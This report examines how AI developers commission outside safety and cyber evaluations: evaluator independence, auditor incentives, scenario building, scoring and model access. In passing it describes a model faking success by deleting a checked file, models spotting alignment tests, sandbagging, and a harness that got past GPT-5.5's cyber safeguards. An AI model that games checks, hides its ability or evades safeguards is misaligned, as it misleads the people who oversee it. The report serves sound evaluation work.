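Some critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, think METR is too close to Anthropic to assess it. Sacks has pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended grants of about $1.5 million to the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's co-chief executive at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

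On this view, refusing Anthropic's money doesn't guarantee METR's independence. METR's staff and donors could lose friendships, future jobs and standing among their peers over a harsh report if they belong to the same social circle as Anthropic's leaders. Evaluators who share Anthropic's worries about advanced AI might instead overstate the danger, and so support policies that the company already favours.

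METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. The 2022 grants went to its former parent organisation, before METR became independent. Both points fairly answer a charge of financial dependence, but the social ties remain.

METR's record is better evidence of independence. In November 2026 it reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR had also interviewed employees. An evaluator anxious to protect Anthropic might have avoided the subject, because the company was preparing to go public and Amodei had called for slower progress across the industry less than two months earlier.

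But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and some investors may welcome faster progress. A finding that Anthropic disputed, or one that delayed a release, would be stronger evidence of METR's independence.

The best reply to the critics is that ties matter less when other people can check the work. If METR publishes its methods and evidence, a reader who distrusts its staff can examine the reasoning. How much the reader can check depends on what the company removes from the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish accepting that Anthropic's redactions to the November report make METR's work harder to check.

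METR's need for access looks like a bigger problem than its friendships. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, stood by their findings after investigating OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. But according to Reuters, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Ties to Anthropic can't explain this, because they were investigating OpenAI. An evaluator with no ties to the industry would face the same pressure if it hoped to be invited back.

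METR therefore seems able to check Anthropic usefully, but it shouldn't be the only organisation that does. At least one of the others should have different donors, different social ties and no need for Anthropic's goodwill.

### The dispute over Accenture

Anthropic's second evaluator raised the opposite difficulty, because it had few reported social ties to Anthropic but a great deal of shared business with it. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work.

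Accenture and Anthropic were already selling AI together. In December 2025 Accenture announced a joint business group with Anthropic and said about 30,000 of its staff would be trained on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called his company's largest deployment to date. The partners also planned products for banks, health services and governments.

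On the day of the evaluation announcement, more than 100 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The number of signatures later passed 200. The signatories wrote that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. They also called for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

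Accenture does not meet the condition on other business. Its fee for the evaluation is probably the smaller worry. Accenture could easily survive losing the fee, because even Anthropic's whole $1 billion, spread over five years, would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Accenture also sells Claude to banks and governments, and a report that Claude was unsafe would reach those customers too. Arthur Andersen had the same kind of conflict at Enron.

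Anthropic has a partial defence. It says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that neither kind of funding exists yet. Anthropic also argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve its assessments. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive, and that Anthropic plans to use other evaluators and Accenture plans to work for other developers.

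Urgency explains why Anthropic is paying for the work, but not why it chose a company that sells its products. Anthropic may have had few alternatives, since most consultancies large enough to invest $1 billion probably do some business with AI companies. Accenture's experience could still help find problems that appear when large organisations use a model, but its word alone shouldn't persuade a sceptic that a model is safe to release.

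### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when the assessed company pays the assessor comes from a field experiment on factories in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). State rules required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator.

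Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years and kept the rest under the old arrangement for comparison. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system, so the plant could no longer choose a lenient one. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent technical staff then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended partly on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

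Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false reports placed emissions just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, which suggests that the terms of the work mattered more than the honesty of individual auditors.

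Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. More accurate reports had made it riskier for a plant to keep breaking the limit.

This is strong evidence that competent auditors can give badly wrong reports when the companies they audit choose and pay them. But the experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Pooled payment alone might have achieved much less, which matters for AI because Anthropic and others have mainly proposed changing the source of the money.

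The Gujarat result is harder to apply to cyber tests. Back-checkers there could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Similarly, if a partner reports that a model broke into a simulated network, a second team can examine the records and rerun the attempt. But if the partner reports that the model failed, a second failure may only mean that both teams wrote poor prompts. Back-checks are therefore better at exposing false successes and sloppy work than at revealing an ability that nobody has yet elicited.

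Gujarat also had a regulator that could require audits and punish polluters, and enough auditors to assign at random. There are few cyber evaluators, and random assignment could give an unreleased model to a team that has never worked with its developer. No one has shown that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. The more likely danger is that a partner stops testing a little early or describes an alarming result too mildly. Fixed fees and random checks might still help, but they are unlikely to bring an 80% improvement.

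### When several developers use one supplier

A partner with many customers depends less on any one of them. But when several developers use the same partner, its faults affect them all, as happened with Irregular in 2026, and so do its blind spots.

A simple example shows what changes. Suppose three developers each build a model with the same new attack ability, and any supplier has a 10% chance of missing it. If the developers use three suppliers whose misses are independent, the chance that all three suppliers miss the ability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they share one supplier, and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

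Sharing one supplier leaves the average developer's chance of missing the ability at 10%, but the industry loses the chance that one developer's discovery will warn the others. With three suppliers, at least one developer almost certainly finds the ability, and the others can look again. If they share a supplier, all three may miss it and release their models, believing that separate tests have cleared them.

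Sharing a supplier also has advantages. A firm that runs the same tasks on several companies' models can compare them fairly and may notice an odd result that a newcomer would accept. When it fixes a fault, every customer benefits. It also gets more practice, which matters in a field with so few experts. It therefore makes more sense to add suppliers than to break up a good one.

Developers may find it hard to see how much their tests rely on the same sources. Two partners might buy environments from the same firm or use the same public challenges. Irregular lists the UK government among the bodies it has worked with, so developers can't assume that a test by a government institute is separate from a test by Irregular. A developer should ask each partner where its scenarios, environments and harness come from.

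The problem extends to nonprofits. METR investigated the 2026 incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies have chosen it for embedded work. If METR tends to overlook a certain kind of evidence, it may overlook it at both companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities shouldn't control oversight.

### Remedies and what they cost

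Hiring several partners is the simplest remedy, and a developer can do it without waiting for a new law. It requires more fees and staff time, and it increases the risk that someone steals the model. The developer gets a second opinion only if some of the partners examine the same question. OpenAI's four assessors have different subjects. Apollo Research, for example, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, while METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Together they cover more subjects than one assessor could, but if Apollo misses something in its own area, the others may never look there.

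Confidentiality rules could make this harder. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but a small evaluator would have to divide its few experts between customers. If the rule covered whole organisations rather than individual staff, each evaluator would depend on a single developer for access.

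Rotation means replacing a partner after a set period so that the relationship doesn't become too comfortable. European Union rules require banks and listed companies to change audit firms, generally after ten years. AI testing would need a much shorter cycle because developers release models every few months. After each change, the new partner needs time to learn how the model uses its tools, and results are harder to compare between model versions. Because so few firms are qualified, a developer might soon have to return to the first one. It could limit the disruption by keeping one partner for comparison and rotating a second.

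Pooled funding makes evaluators more independent because the developer no longer decides whom to pay. Each company contributes to a fund, which chooses and pays the evaluators. Boiler inspection is a precedent. After a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which Koivula and Tlaie describe as the start of the TÜV safety inspection system. A fund for AI would need rules on how much each company pays, which evaluators qualify and who assigns the work. If developers controlled the fund's board, the conflict of interest would remain. The fund also couldn't grant access to a model, so a company could still deny access to an evaluator it disliked.

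Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or commissions and pays one. They want a separate body to decide which organisations qualify and to check that those organisations continue to meet the standard. Some American states have begun to move towards such a system. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a bill for a pilot scheme that lets the state select up to five expert-led organisations to assess AI systems. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce. Licensing could screen out evaluators with obvious conflicts of interest, but strict rules might leave too few to do the work.

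Public institutes take no commercial payment, and a government can give them legal powers that no private partner has. But institutes cost taxpayers money and have to compete with AI companies for staff. A government keen to promote its AI industry may also cut an institute's budget or narrow its brief. An institute is most useful alongside private partners, because it is unlikely to face the same pressures.

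A developer that must commission tests now can write parts of the Gujarat design into its contracts. It can agree a fixed fee before testing starts, payable whatever the result. It can hire the partner for several releases and give up the right to end the contract early except for stated causes, such as a security breach. It can also send a random sample of the partner's runs to another organisation to check the records and repeat some of the attempts. Neither the developer nor the partner should choose the sample.

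## Building the scenario

After a partner is under contract, the next step is to write the scenario and build the environment it runs in. A mistake at this stage affects every run. For example, if the builder forgets to create an account that the model needs, all the runs will fail and the model will look weaker than it is.

One scenario that Irregular has described tests whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach sensitive data in a production database, the live database a business runs on. The model has to find out what systems the company has, obtain credentials, learn about the database's environment, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular used the same scenario for several developers.

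### Choosing the threat

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, start with the decision the test will inform. A company deciding whether to release a model may need a different test from a government deciding whether to restrict access to it. The test's builder then works out who might do harm and how, which abilities would make a critical difference to that person, and how much of each ability would be dangerous.

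The paper's worked example also involves insiders. An official worries that software developers employed at critical infrastructure sites could use a model to attack their own workplace. These developers can already program and already know the site, so testing a model on either skill would reveal little. They may not know how to move between machines on a network while keeping the ability to run harmful code, so the test concentrates on that. The paper suggests a threshold of 10% for how often the model's code does this and causes damage.

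Only the developer can say what decision it faces, but either the developer or the outside evaluator may have good evidence about threats. A security firm learns from incidents at many companies, and a developer can see what people try to do with its models. Irregular says that both its customers and its own threat modelling pointed to the threat of a malicious employee.

Google DeepMind relied heavily on the second kind of evidence for *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Its researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They also used a public database of major incidents and reports from Mandiant, which helps organisations recover from breaches. From these they picked seven patterns of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial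 of service, interception of communications, attacks through previously unknown flaws, and two ways of attacking websites.

The researchers then looked for the phases of an attack that cost the most, since a model that made an expensive phase cheap could put the attack within reach of more people. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what each phase of 13 famous attacks would cost to repeat for someone of median skill at the company with no AI tools. The researchers called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total cost. Preparing the means of attack was a bottleneck in nine attacks and took 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. After this analysis, the team chose 50 unpublished challenges from Irregular's library that tested the bottleneck skills.

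This is a more careful way to choose challenges than using whatever a public benchmark contains, and it affected the findings. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the challenges on staying hidden but only 6.25% of those on exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that existing tests gave too little attention to evasion, among other things. But the groups of challenges were small. The percentages would fit 6 successes out of 15 and 1 out of 16, so a few different results would have narrowed the gap considerably.

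The method also misses some threats. All ten experts worked for one company, and records of past misuse show only what attackers did with the models of the time. An insider could use some of the same techniques, but none of the seven patterns starts with a dishonest employee, so a developer that relied on the list alone might never have asked for Irregular's scenario.

### One step or the whole attack

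Next, the builder has to turn the threat into an objective and decide how much of the attack to include. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the firm's scenario tests, distinguishes single tasks, paths of several steps, and whole campaigns with more than one route to the goal. A model that is good at every step may still fail at the whole attack, so splitting the malicious employee's attack into five separate challenges could give misleading results, although it would take less work.

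Suppose a model completes each of five steps 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole chain about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

| Success at each step | Five-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

A modest improvement at each step therefore greatly increases the chance of completing the whole attack. If a new version raises the success rate per step from 80% to 95%, the completion rate more than doubles, from 33% to 77%. Someone who saw only the single-task scores could easily miss the size of this change.

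Real steps are rarely independent. If the model's failures all come from misunderstanding the objective, they will occur in the same runs, and it could complete the chain up to 80% of the time. But a wrong conclusion during reconnaissance can spoil every later step and push the rate below 33%. If the model can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, its success rate rises to 96% per step and 82% for the chain.

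Because these effects pull in different directions, evaluators have to run a scenario to learn its result and can't work it out from single-task scores. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.2-Codex did well on individual security skills but completed none of the scenarios. That result is now out of date, and the firm has since written that models can chain tasks into full operations. Single tasks are still useful for finding where a chain fails.

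Developers can get single tasks from public benchmarks. They are more likely to need outside help to build a full scenario, because the builder has to know which steps are hard and how they depend on each other.

### Building the company

Irregular's staff begin with real incidents. They record the attackers' decisions and constraints, along with details of the target's systems, and turn this into an attack tree. An attack tree is a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. They then build a new network that resembles a real organisation's but isn't copied from a published challenge. For the malicious employee, the data in the production database would be at the top of the tree, with the possible ways to reach it underneath.

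The network needs ordinary clutter as well as a target. CyScenarioBench environments include internal websites, old systems and careless settings. Some have simulated employees, who respond to manipulation attempts more or less cautiously depending on their jobs. Clutter makes a test harder but more realistic. In a bare network with three machines and ten files, almost everything the model finds is a clue, whereas a real company has many files that lead nowhere.

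The builder must also decide the model's starting position. Irregular treats this as a separate part of the design in its FrontierCyber tests, covering the access, tools, information and budget that a model starts with. It matters a lot when the attacker is an employee, who already has some access and knows the company. If the model gets too little access or information, the scenario becomes an attack by an outsider. In the malicious-employee scenario, the instructions gave the target's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it. Irregular had invented the name, but it later turned out to match a real domain.

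Outside builders probably have their biggest advantage at this stage. SpecterOps, a security company, says on its sales page *Cyber Ranges for AI* that its scenarios use routes its staff have taken through clients' networks. Even AISI got outside help with this work, and thanks SpecterOps for designing and building the ranges used in its research on multi-step attacks. But a firm that builds from past jobs may repeat the methods it knows best. It also knows the model less well than the developer does, so the developer should test the connection between harness and environment before the real runs start.

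### How real it should look

Irregular admits that its simulations can't fully reproduce a working company. A model may notice that every account is a day old, or that nobody has sent an email since the network started, and conclude that it is in a test. It might then attack more freely because no real person can get hurt, or it might hold back.

How much it matters if a model recognises the test depends on what the developer wants to learn. Many capability tests tell the model openly that it is taking part in an exercise, which may help by making it less likely to refuse. But if the developer wants to know whether a model would help a real criminal, or stay within its limits when nobody seems to be watching, a model that recognises the test can spoil the result. One scenario can't easily serve both purposes, so the developer should say which it wants before the partner starts building.

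More realism also creates risks. Irregular argues that some scenarios need controlled internet access because real attackers have it, but internet access makes a scenario harder to contain. A convincing fake company is harder to tell from a real one, and in a few of the 2026 runs, models mistook a real site for part of Irregular's exercise.

A tester can check whether the model recognised the test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, then comparing those runs with the others. The developer is better placed to do this, since partners often don't see the unedited reasoning. The check will miss a model that recognises the test without writing it down.

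### Obstacles and defences

A model can't show that it can avoid detection unless something in the environment detects attacks. CyScenarioBench includes monitoring tools that respond to what the attacker does. The builder has to decide whether an alarm ends the run, locks an account or is only recorded. This choice can change the result a great deal. In the five-step example, a model that could retry each failed step completed the chain 82% of the time. If the defences ended the run at the first mistake, its completion rate would fall back to 33%.

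Limits on time and commands can also be obstacles. The DeepMind researchers allowed 30 interactions per challenge, with one command each. That would be far too few for the malicious-employee scenario, where runs could last hundreds of turns.

Scenario builders sometimes add false clues. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a search for a cryptographic flaw in code whose variable names refer to unrelated standards. Such names can substantially reduce a language model's performance, though a human expert might soon learn to ignore them. Real systems contain misleading names too, so a few false clues are realistic, but too many would lower the model's score without showing that it is any less dangerous against an ordinary target.

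A security firm is usually better than the developer at choosing realistic defences because it has seen what companies install. The developer knows more about what confuses its model, and could use that knowledge to remove unfair obstacles or, if it wanted a low score, to add them. The firm should therefore have the final say on obstacles and keep a record of any the developer asks for.

### Proving that the task can be solved

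When a model fails a scenario, it can be hard to tell whether the task was impossible or just difficult. The builder therefore needs to complete the scenario before testing begins, preferably with a script that anyone can rerun. SpecterOps advertises ranges with known completion paths partly for this reason. A software update can later close a route, or a credential can expire, and rerunning the script before each batch of tests would catch both problems.

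The builder also has to look for routes that are too easy. Gekker and colleagues describe an AI system that had to debug a program and scored points when its output matched a certain file. It deleted the file and returned nothing, which earned it a nearly perfect score. The malicious-employee scenario would have a similar weakness if someone left a copy of the sensitive data on an unprotected machine. The paper recommends mapping every output that would pass, to make sure none is easier to produce than the intended solution. This is difficult in a large network, so it helps to give the scenario to a tester who had no part in building it, and to read the first few successful runs before counting any.

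FrontierCyber uses real systems, which makes it more realistic but leaves it without a known solution. Irregular can't be sure beforehand that a solution exists or how hard it will be to find. The firm predicts the difficulty, then revises its estimate after seeing what models accomplish. It also places markers in the environment that show when a model has reached information it shouldn't be able to see, even if the model never completes the objective.

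These tests are good for finding out what a strong model can do. They are weaker evidence that a model can't do something, because a failure may only mean there was nothing to find. They also go out of date as flaws become public and owners repair them. Irregular says that even on the same version of the benchmark, a run from June isn't comparable with another model's run from September. A planted flaw with a known solution is often more useful for supporting a claim that a model falls below a capability threshold.

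### Measuring difficulty against human skill

A score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing who else could do the task, and the most direct way to find out is to ask people to try it. SpecterOps offers comparisons with human completion rates, and a security firm can find suitable volunteers among its own staff more easily than most developers can. But each attempt at a long scenario may take a professional several days, and each person can attempt it only once without prior knowledge of it.

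Some benchmarks reuse results from hacking competitions, for instance by recording how long the first team took to solve each challenge. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* lists problems with this measure. Teams choose which challenges to try first, some live in other time zones, and a stronger field makes every challenge look easier. A simple solution can also take hours if the computer has to try many combinations.

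SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits), which Irregular released in February 2025, replaces the competition with structured judgement. An assessor who knows the solution answers questions about four components of the challenge.

| Component | What the assessor considers |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it an attacker can reach |
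| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaw is, how many types of flaw are involved, and whether it sits in one function or depends on several systems |
| Exploit development | How hard it is to turn the flaw into a working attack, how many techniques this takes, and how hard the attack is to deliver |
| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge the solver needs, for example in cryptography |

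Each of the four components gets a score from 0 to 10. The formula keeps the overall score close to the highest of the four, because a challenge with one very hard part is still very hard when the rest is easy. Irregular rates challenges that score below 4 as easy, so a newcomer to security research could solve them. Challenges from 4 to 6.9 are medium and need an experienced researcher, those from 7 to 8.9 are hard and need an expert, and those from 9 up need top skills. The score covers the whole challenge, including any hints, because a flaw is easier to find when the solver knows where to look.

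Irregular checked SOLVE against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition with 2,073 registered teams. In a simple linear fit, SOLVE scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in first solve time, both on a logarithmic scale. The two competition measures accounted for only 88% of the variation in each other, so SOLVE came fairly close to the best result to be expected. However, Irregular chose the 16 challenges itself, and it found the scores about as good as the competition's own difficulty labels. SOLVE's main advantage over those labels is that it shows where the difficulty lies and lets people compare challenges from different sources.

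The original SOLVE covers only challenges in which the solver can read the code, so it can't score the malicious-employee scenario. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends it to whole operations. SOLVE+ keeps vulnerability research and exploit development and adds reconnaissance, staying hidden, manipulating people, and planning. Assessors split a scenario into steps and score each step on every ability except planning, which gets one score for the whole operation.

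The scale is roughly exponential, so the formula converts the scores before adding them. For a step that scores 3.0 on exploit development and 1.9 on staying hidden, the combined score is ln(e^3.0 + e^1.9 − 1) = 3.2. Subtracting 1 ensures that an ability with a score of zero adds nothing. The same method combines the steps into a scenario score, and then a fifth of the planning score is added.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step exercise that imitates a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The exercise comes from MITRE, an American nonprofit. The hardest step scores 3.4, so every step is in the easy band. Planning scores 4.2 and adds 0.84 to the score for the whole operation, which is 5.4, or medium. As in the chain calculation, a long series of easy steps is harder than any one of them.

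These are all estimates of how hard a task is for people. Irregular says it isn't clear that the same tasks are hard for models, and the example of misleading names suggests that they sometimes aren't. Different experts may also give the same challenge different scores. The firm scores each scenario before any model attempts it and has a colleague review the scores, which prevents anyone from changing them to suit a result. But a partner that overrates its own scenarios will make the models that solve them look more capable than they are. Developers can also use the method, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight*. A customer could therefore score a sample of the partner's scenarios without seeing the partner's scores, then compare the two sets.

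### Fixing the scoring

Gekker and colleagues want everyone to agree on thresholds while designing the test, because a dispute is much more damaging once the results are in. In the malicious employee scenario, they would need to agree on whether a run counts as a success if the model reaches the data but sets off an alarm. If the model reaches the data in 12 of 20 runs and avoids detection in only 2 of those, the developer could report a success rate of 60% or 10%. The developer should choose which definition of success to use before the first run.

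Whether to give credit for separate steps depends on the threat. A single pass or fail score suits a scenario in which a model might attack on its own. Scores for each step are more useful when a person is using the model, since that person may be able to get past a step where the model fails. In the five-step example, an employee who could complete one failed step would raise the completion rate from 33% to 74%. A pass rate from unaided runs would therefore understate the danger in the scenario Irregular set out to test.

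The scoring plan should also fix the number of runs. If the threshold is a 10% success rate, a model exactly at the threshold would fail all of its first ten runs about 35% of the time (0.9^10). It takes 29 independent runs to bring that chance below 5%. The developer has to choose the threshold because it makes the resulting decision, but the partner should count the successes.

### Keeping the scenario secret

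Gekker and colleagues describe how a leaked challenge can produce a false success. A model that was supposed to extract a flag from a file wrote out a command and the file's correct contents without running anything, and it passed. It had apparently learned the answer in training. To prevent this, Irregular builds each scenario from scratch and keeps it private.

When a test is secret, outsiders can't check whether the route works, the defences are reasonable or the difficulty score is fair. If more people had looked at the malicious-employee scenario, someone might have noticed that its fictional name belonged to somebody. A partner can reduce the problem by letting another evaluator examine its scenarios in confidence, and by publishing them once it stops using them. Irregular also scored a public MITRE exercise, which helps because readers can check its judgement on at least that attack.

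Sharing a scenario among developers makes their models easier to compare, but each use is another chance for it to leak. For illustration, suppose each use carries a 2% chance that records of the test will end up in training data. If four developers each test three models, there are twelve uses, and the chance of at least one leak is about 22%. After a leak, that developer's later models would have trained on records of the test, so comparing them with other developers' models would no longer be fair.

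Changing a scenario's names and layout between uses gives some protection, but models are good at recognising familiar patterns. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a revised test is different enough if connecting it with the old one is harder than solving it, but concede that this is difficult to establish. It is safer to give each scenario a retirement date and have its replacement ready. A large supplier can do this more easily than a developer's small testing team because several customers share the cost.

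### Suppliers that also sell training environments

At least one security supplier offers AI developers environments for both training and evaluation. Bugcrowd, best known for paying outside researchers to find flaws in its clients' software, launched a set of reinforcement learning environments for AI companies in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Models practise finding, exploiting and repairing flaws in real programs, and get a reward signal at each step. On its sales page, *Cybersecurity RL environments for frontier AI*, Bugcrowd claims to have more than 100,000 environments and offers them for training agents and measuring where they succeed. IT Brief New Zealand also describes the service as serving both purposes.

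A supplier has reason to build both evaluations and training environments, because the work is similar and training is a large market. In a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. But a damaging evaluation could put the supplier's training sales to the same customer at risk.

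The tests may also become less informative. Even if the supplier never reuses a task, the same people may write both the training tasks and the tests, with similar networks, hiding places and flaws. A model trained on those tasks would learn the supplier's habits and score higher on the tests than its general ability warrants. The developer might then wrongly dismiss an alarming score as the effect of practice. The supplier would also be in the awkward position of reporting that its own product had helped make a model dangerous.

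Nothing suggests that Bugcrowd has biased an evaluation. Irregular and SpecterOps present their scenarios for models as evaluation tools, but a customer should still ask every supplier whether it sells training material, and to whom. If a supplier does sell it, the contract can require separate staff and code for the tests. The developer can also run the model on scenarios of similar difficulty from a firm that supplied none of the model's training material. If the model does much better on the first supplier's tests, training on that supplier's material has probably inflated the score.

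## Agreeing access, safeguards and time

Once the scenario works, the developer decides which version of the model to give the partner, whether to reduce its safeguards, how much of its reasoning to show, and how much help, computing power and time to provide. A restriction in any of these areas usually lowers the score, and the partner can't tell from the score alone which restriction was responsible.

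### What the partner needs

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A partner that gets only an early checkpoint may test a weaker model than the public will use, as ARC Evals did with GPT-4. If it waits for the final one, it may have only a few days before release. For o3, OpenAI supplied both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). A partner with both can get its setup working on the early version and use the last days to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

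Training teaches a model to refuse some requests, so it may still refuse after the classifiers are switched off. To measure what the model can do, the partner needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request. In a biology test by the nonprofit SecureBio, Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions. On the questions it answered, it did better than an unreleased checkpoint that refused nothing and scored 56.2%. If SecureBio had counted refusals as failures, Opus 4 would have scored below 50% however much it knew. In a cyber test, a model that refuses partway through an attack can look like one that got stuck there.

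A partner testing the safeguards themselves needs them switched on and should try as hard as a capable attacker to get past them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how AISI's experts built a special harness to attack GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a single method that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided. The safeguards might have looked sound if the experts had used simpler prompting.

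Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but developers often hide the raw text from users. A partner that can read it has a better chance of noticing when a model gives up early or fails on purpose (sandbagging). In a test by Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 understood that high scores might block its release and still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning, but not its answers, showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples.

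The harness matters most in long attacks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which keeps important information from earlier in a long run. It now asks partners to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. The baseline is a useful check because a harness that scores below it probably isn't getting the most out of the model. Partners should also use their own harnesses, so that they don't share all of the developer's blind spots.

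Computing power has a similar effect. On AISI's cyber range, raising the budget for an attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Fifty attempts at the higher budget would take 5 billion tokens, which would cost $25,000 for a single scenario at a hypothetical price of $5 per million. Developers can cover this with free credits, but the partner also needs a rate limit high enough to use them. METR (2026) says that large tests of unreleased models produce many rate-limit and other connection errors. The partner should rerun any attempt that ends in such an error rather than count it as a failure by the model.

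### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these arrangements into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below it. The last column of the table applies the levels to Irregular's malicious-employee scenario.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | What the partner could learn |
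|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries, outputs and raw reasoning; a helpful-only version; control over classifiers | System prompt, tools, safeguards, and short statements about in-house results | Whether the model can reach the database with good prompts and tools |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the partner's data; sampling settings; the probability of each token | A detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | Whether some extra training gets the model past a step where it fails |
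| AL3 (white-box) | The model's internal signals; fine-tuning with the partner's own training objective | Full in-house reports and a breakdown of the training data | Whether the model held back, or had trained on similar attacks |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for a model that is much more capable than the last. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the result. They think developers could already offer AL2 safely. As of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. They worked from public information, so they may have missed private arrangements that go further.

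AL2 may not be much more useful than AL1 in a cyber test of a closed model. Fine-tuning shows what an attacker could do after retraining the model, which matters most if the weights are public or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Otherwise, the attacker would have to steal the weights first. Token probabilities help when a test has short answers, because the partner can use them to estimate how often the model would be right without asking it hundreds of times. They are less informative about an attack that takes hundreds of commands, where success depends on how the target network responds to each one.

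Time is a more serious gap. The paper's tables set a minimum of 20 business days for all three levels, in line with the EU code. But Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, so neither had enough time to meet even AL1, however good their access to the model was. The levels can therefore mislead if a developer quotes one as a single grade. A contract should state model access, information and number of days separately.

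### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what a fairly generous package can and can't achieve. It measured general software ability, but the problems it met also arise in cyber tests. METR lists what OpenAI provided:

- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards;
- access to the model's raw reasoning;
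- a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness;
- updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report.

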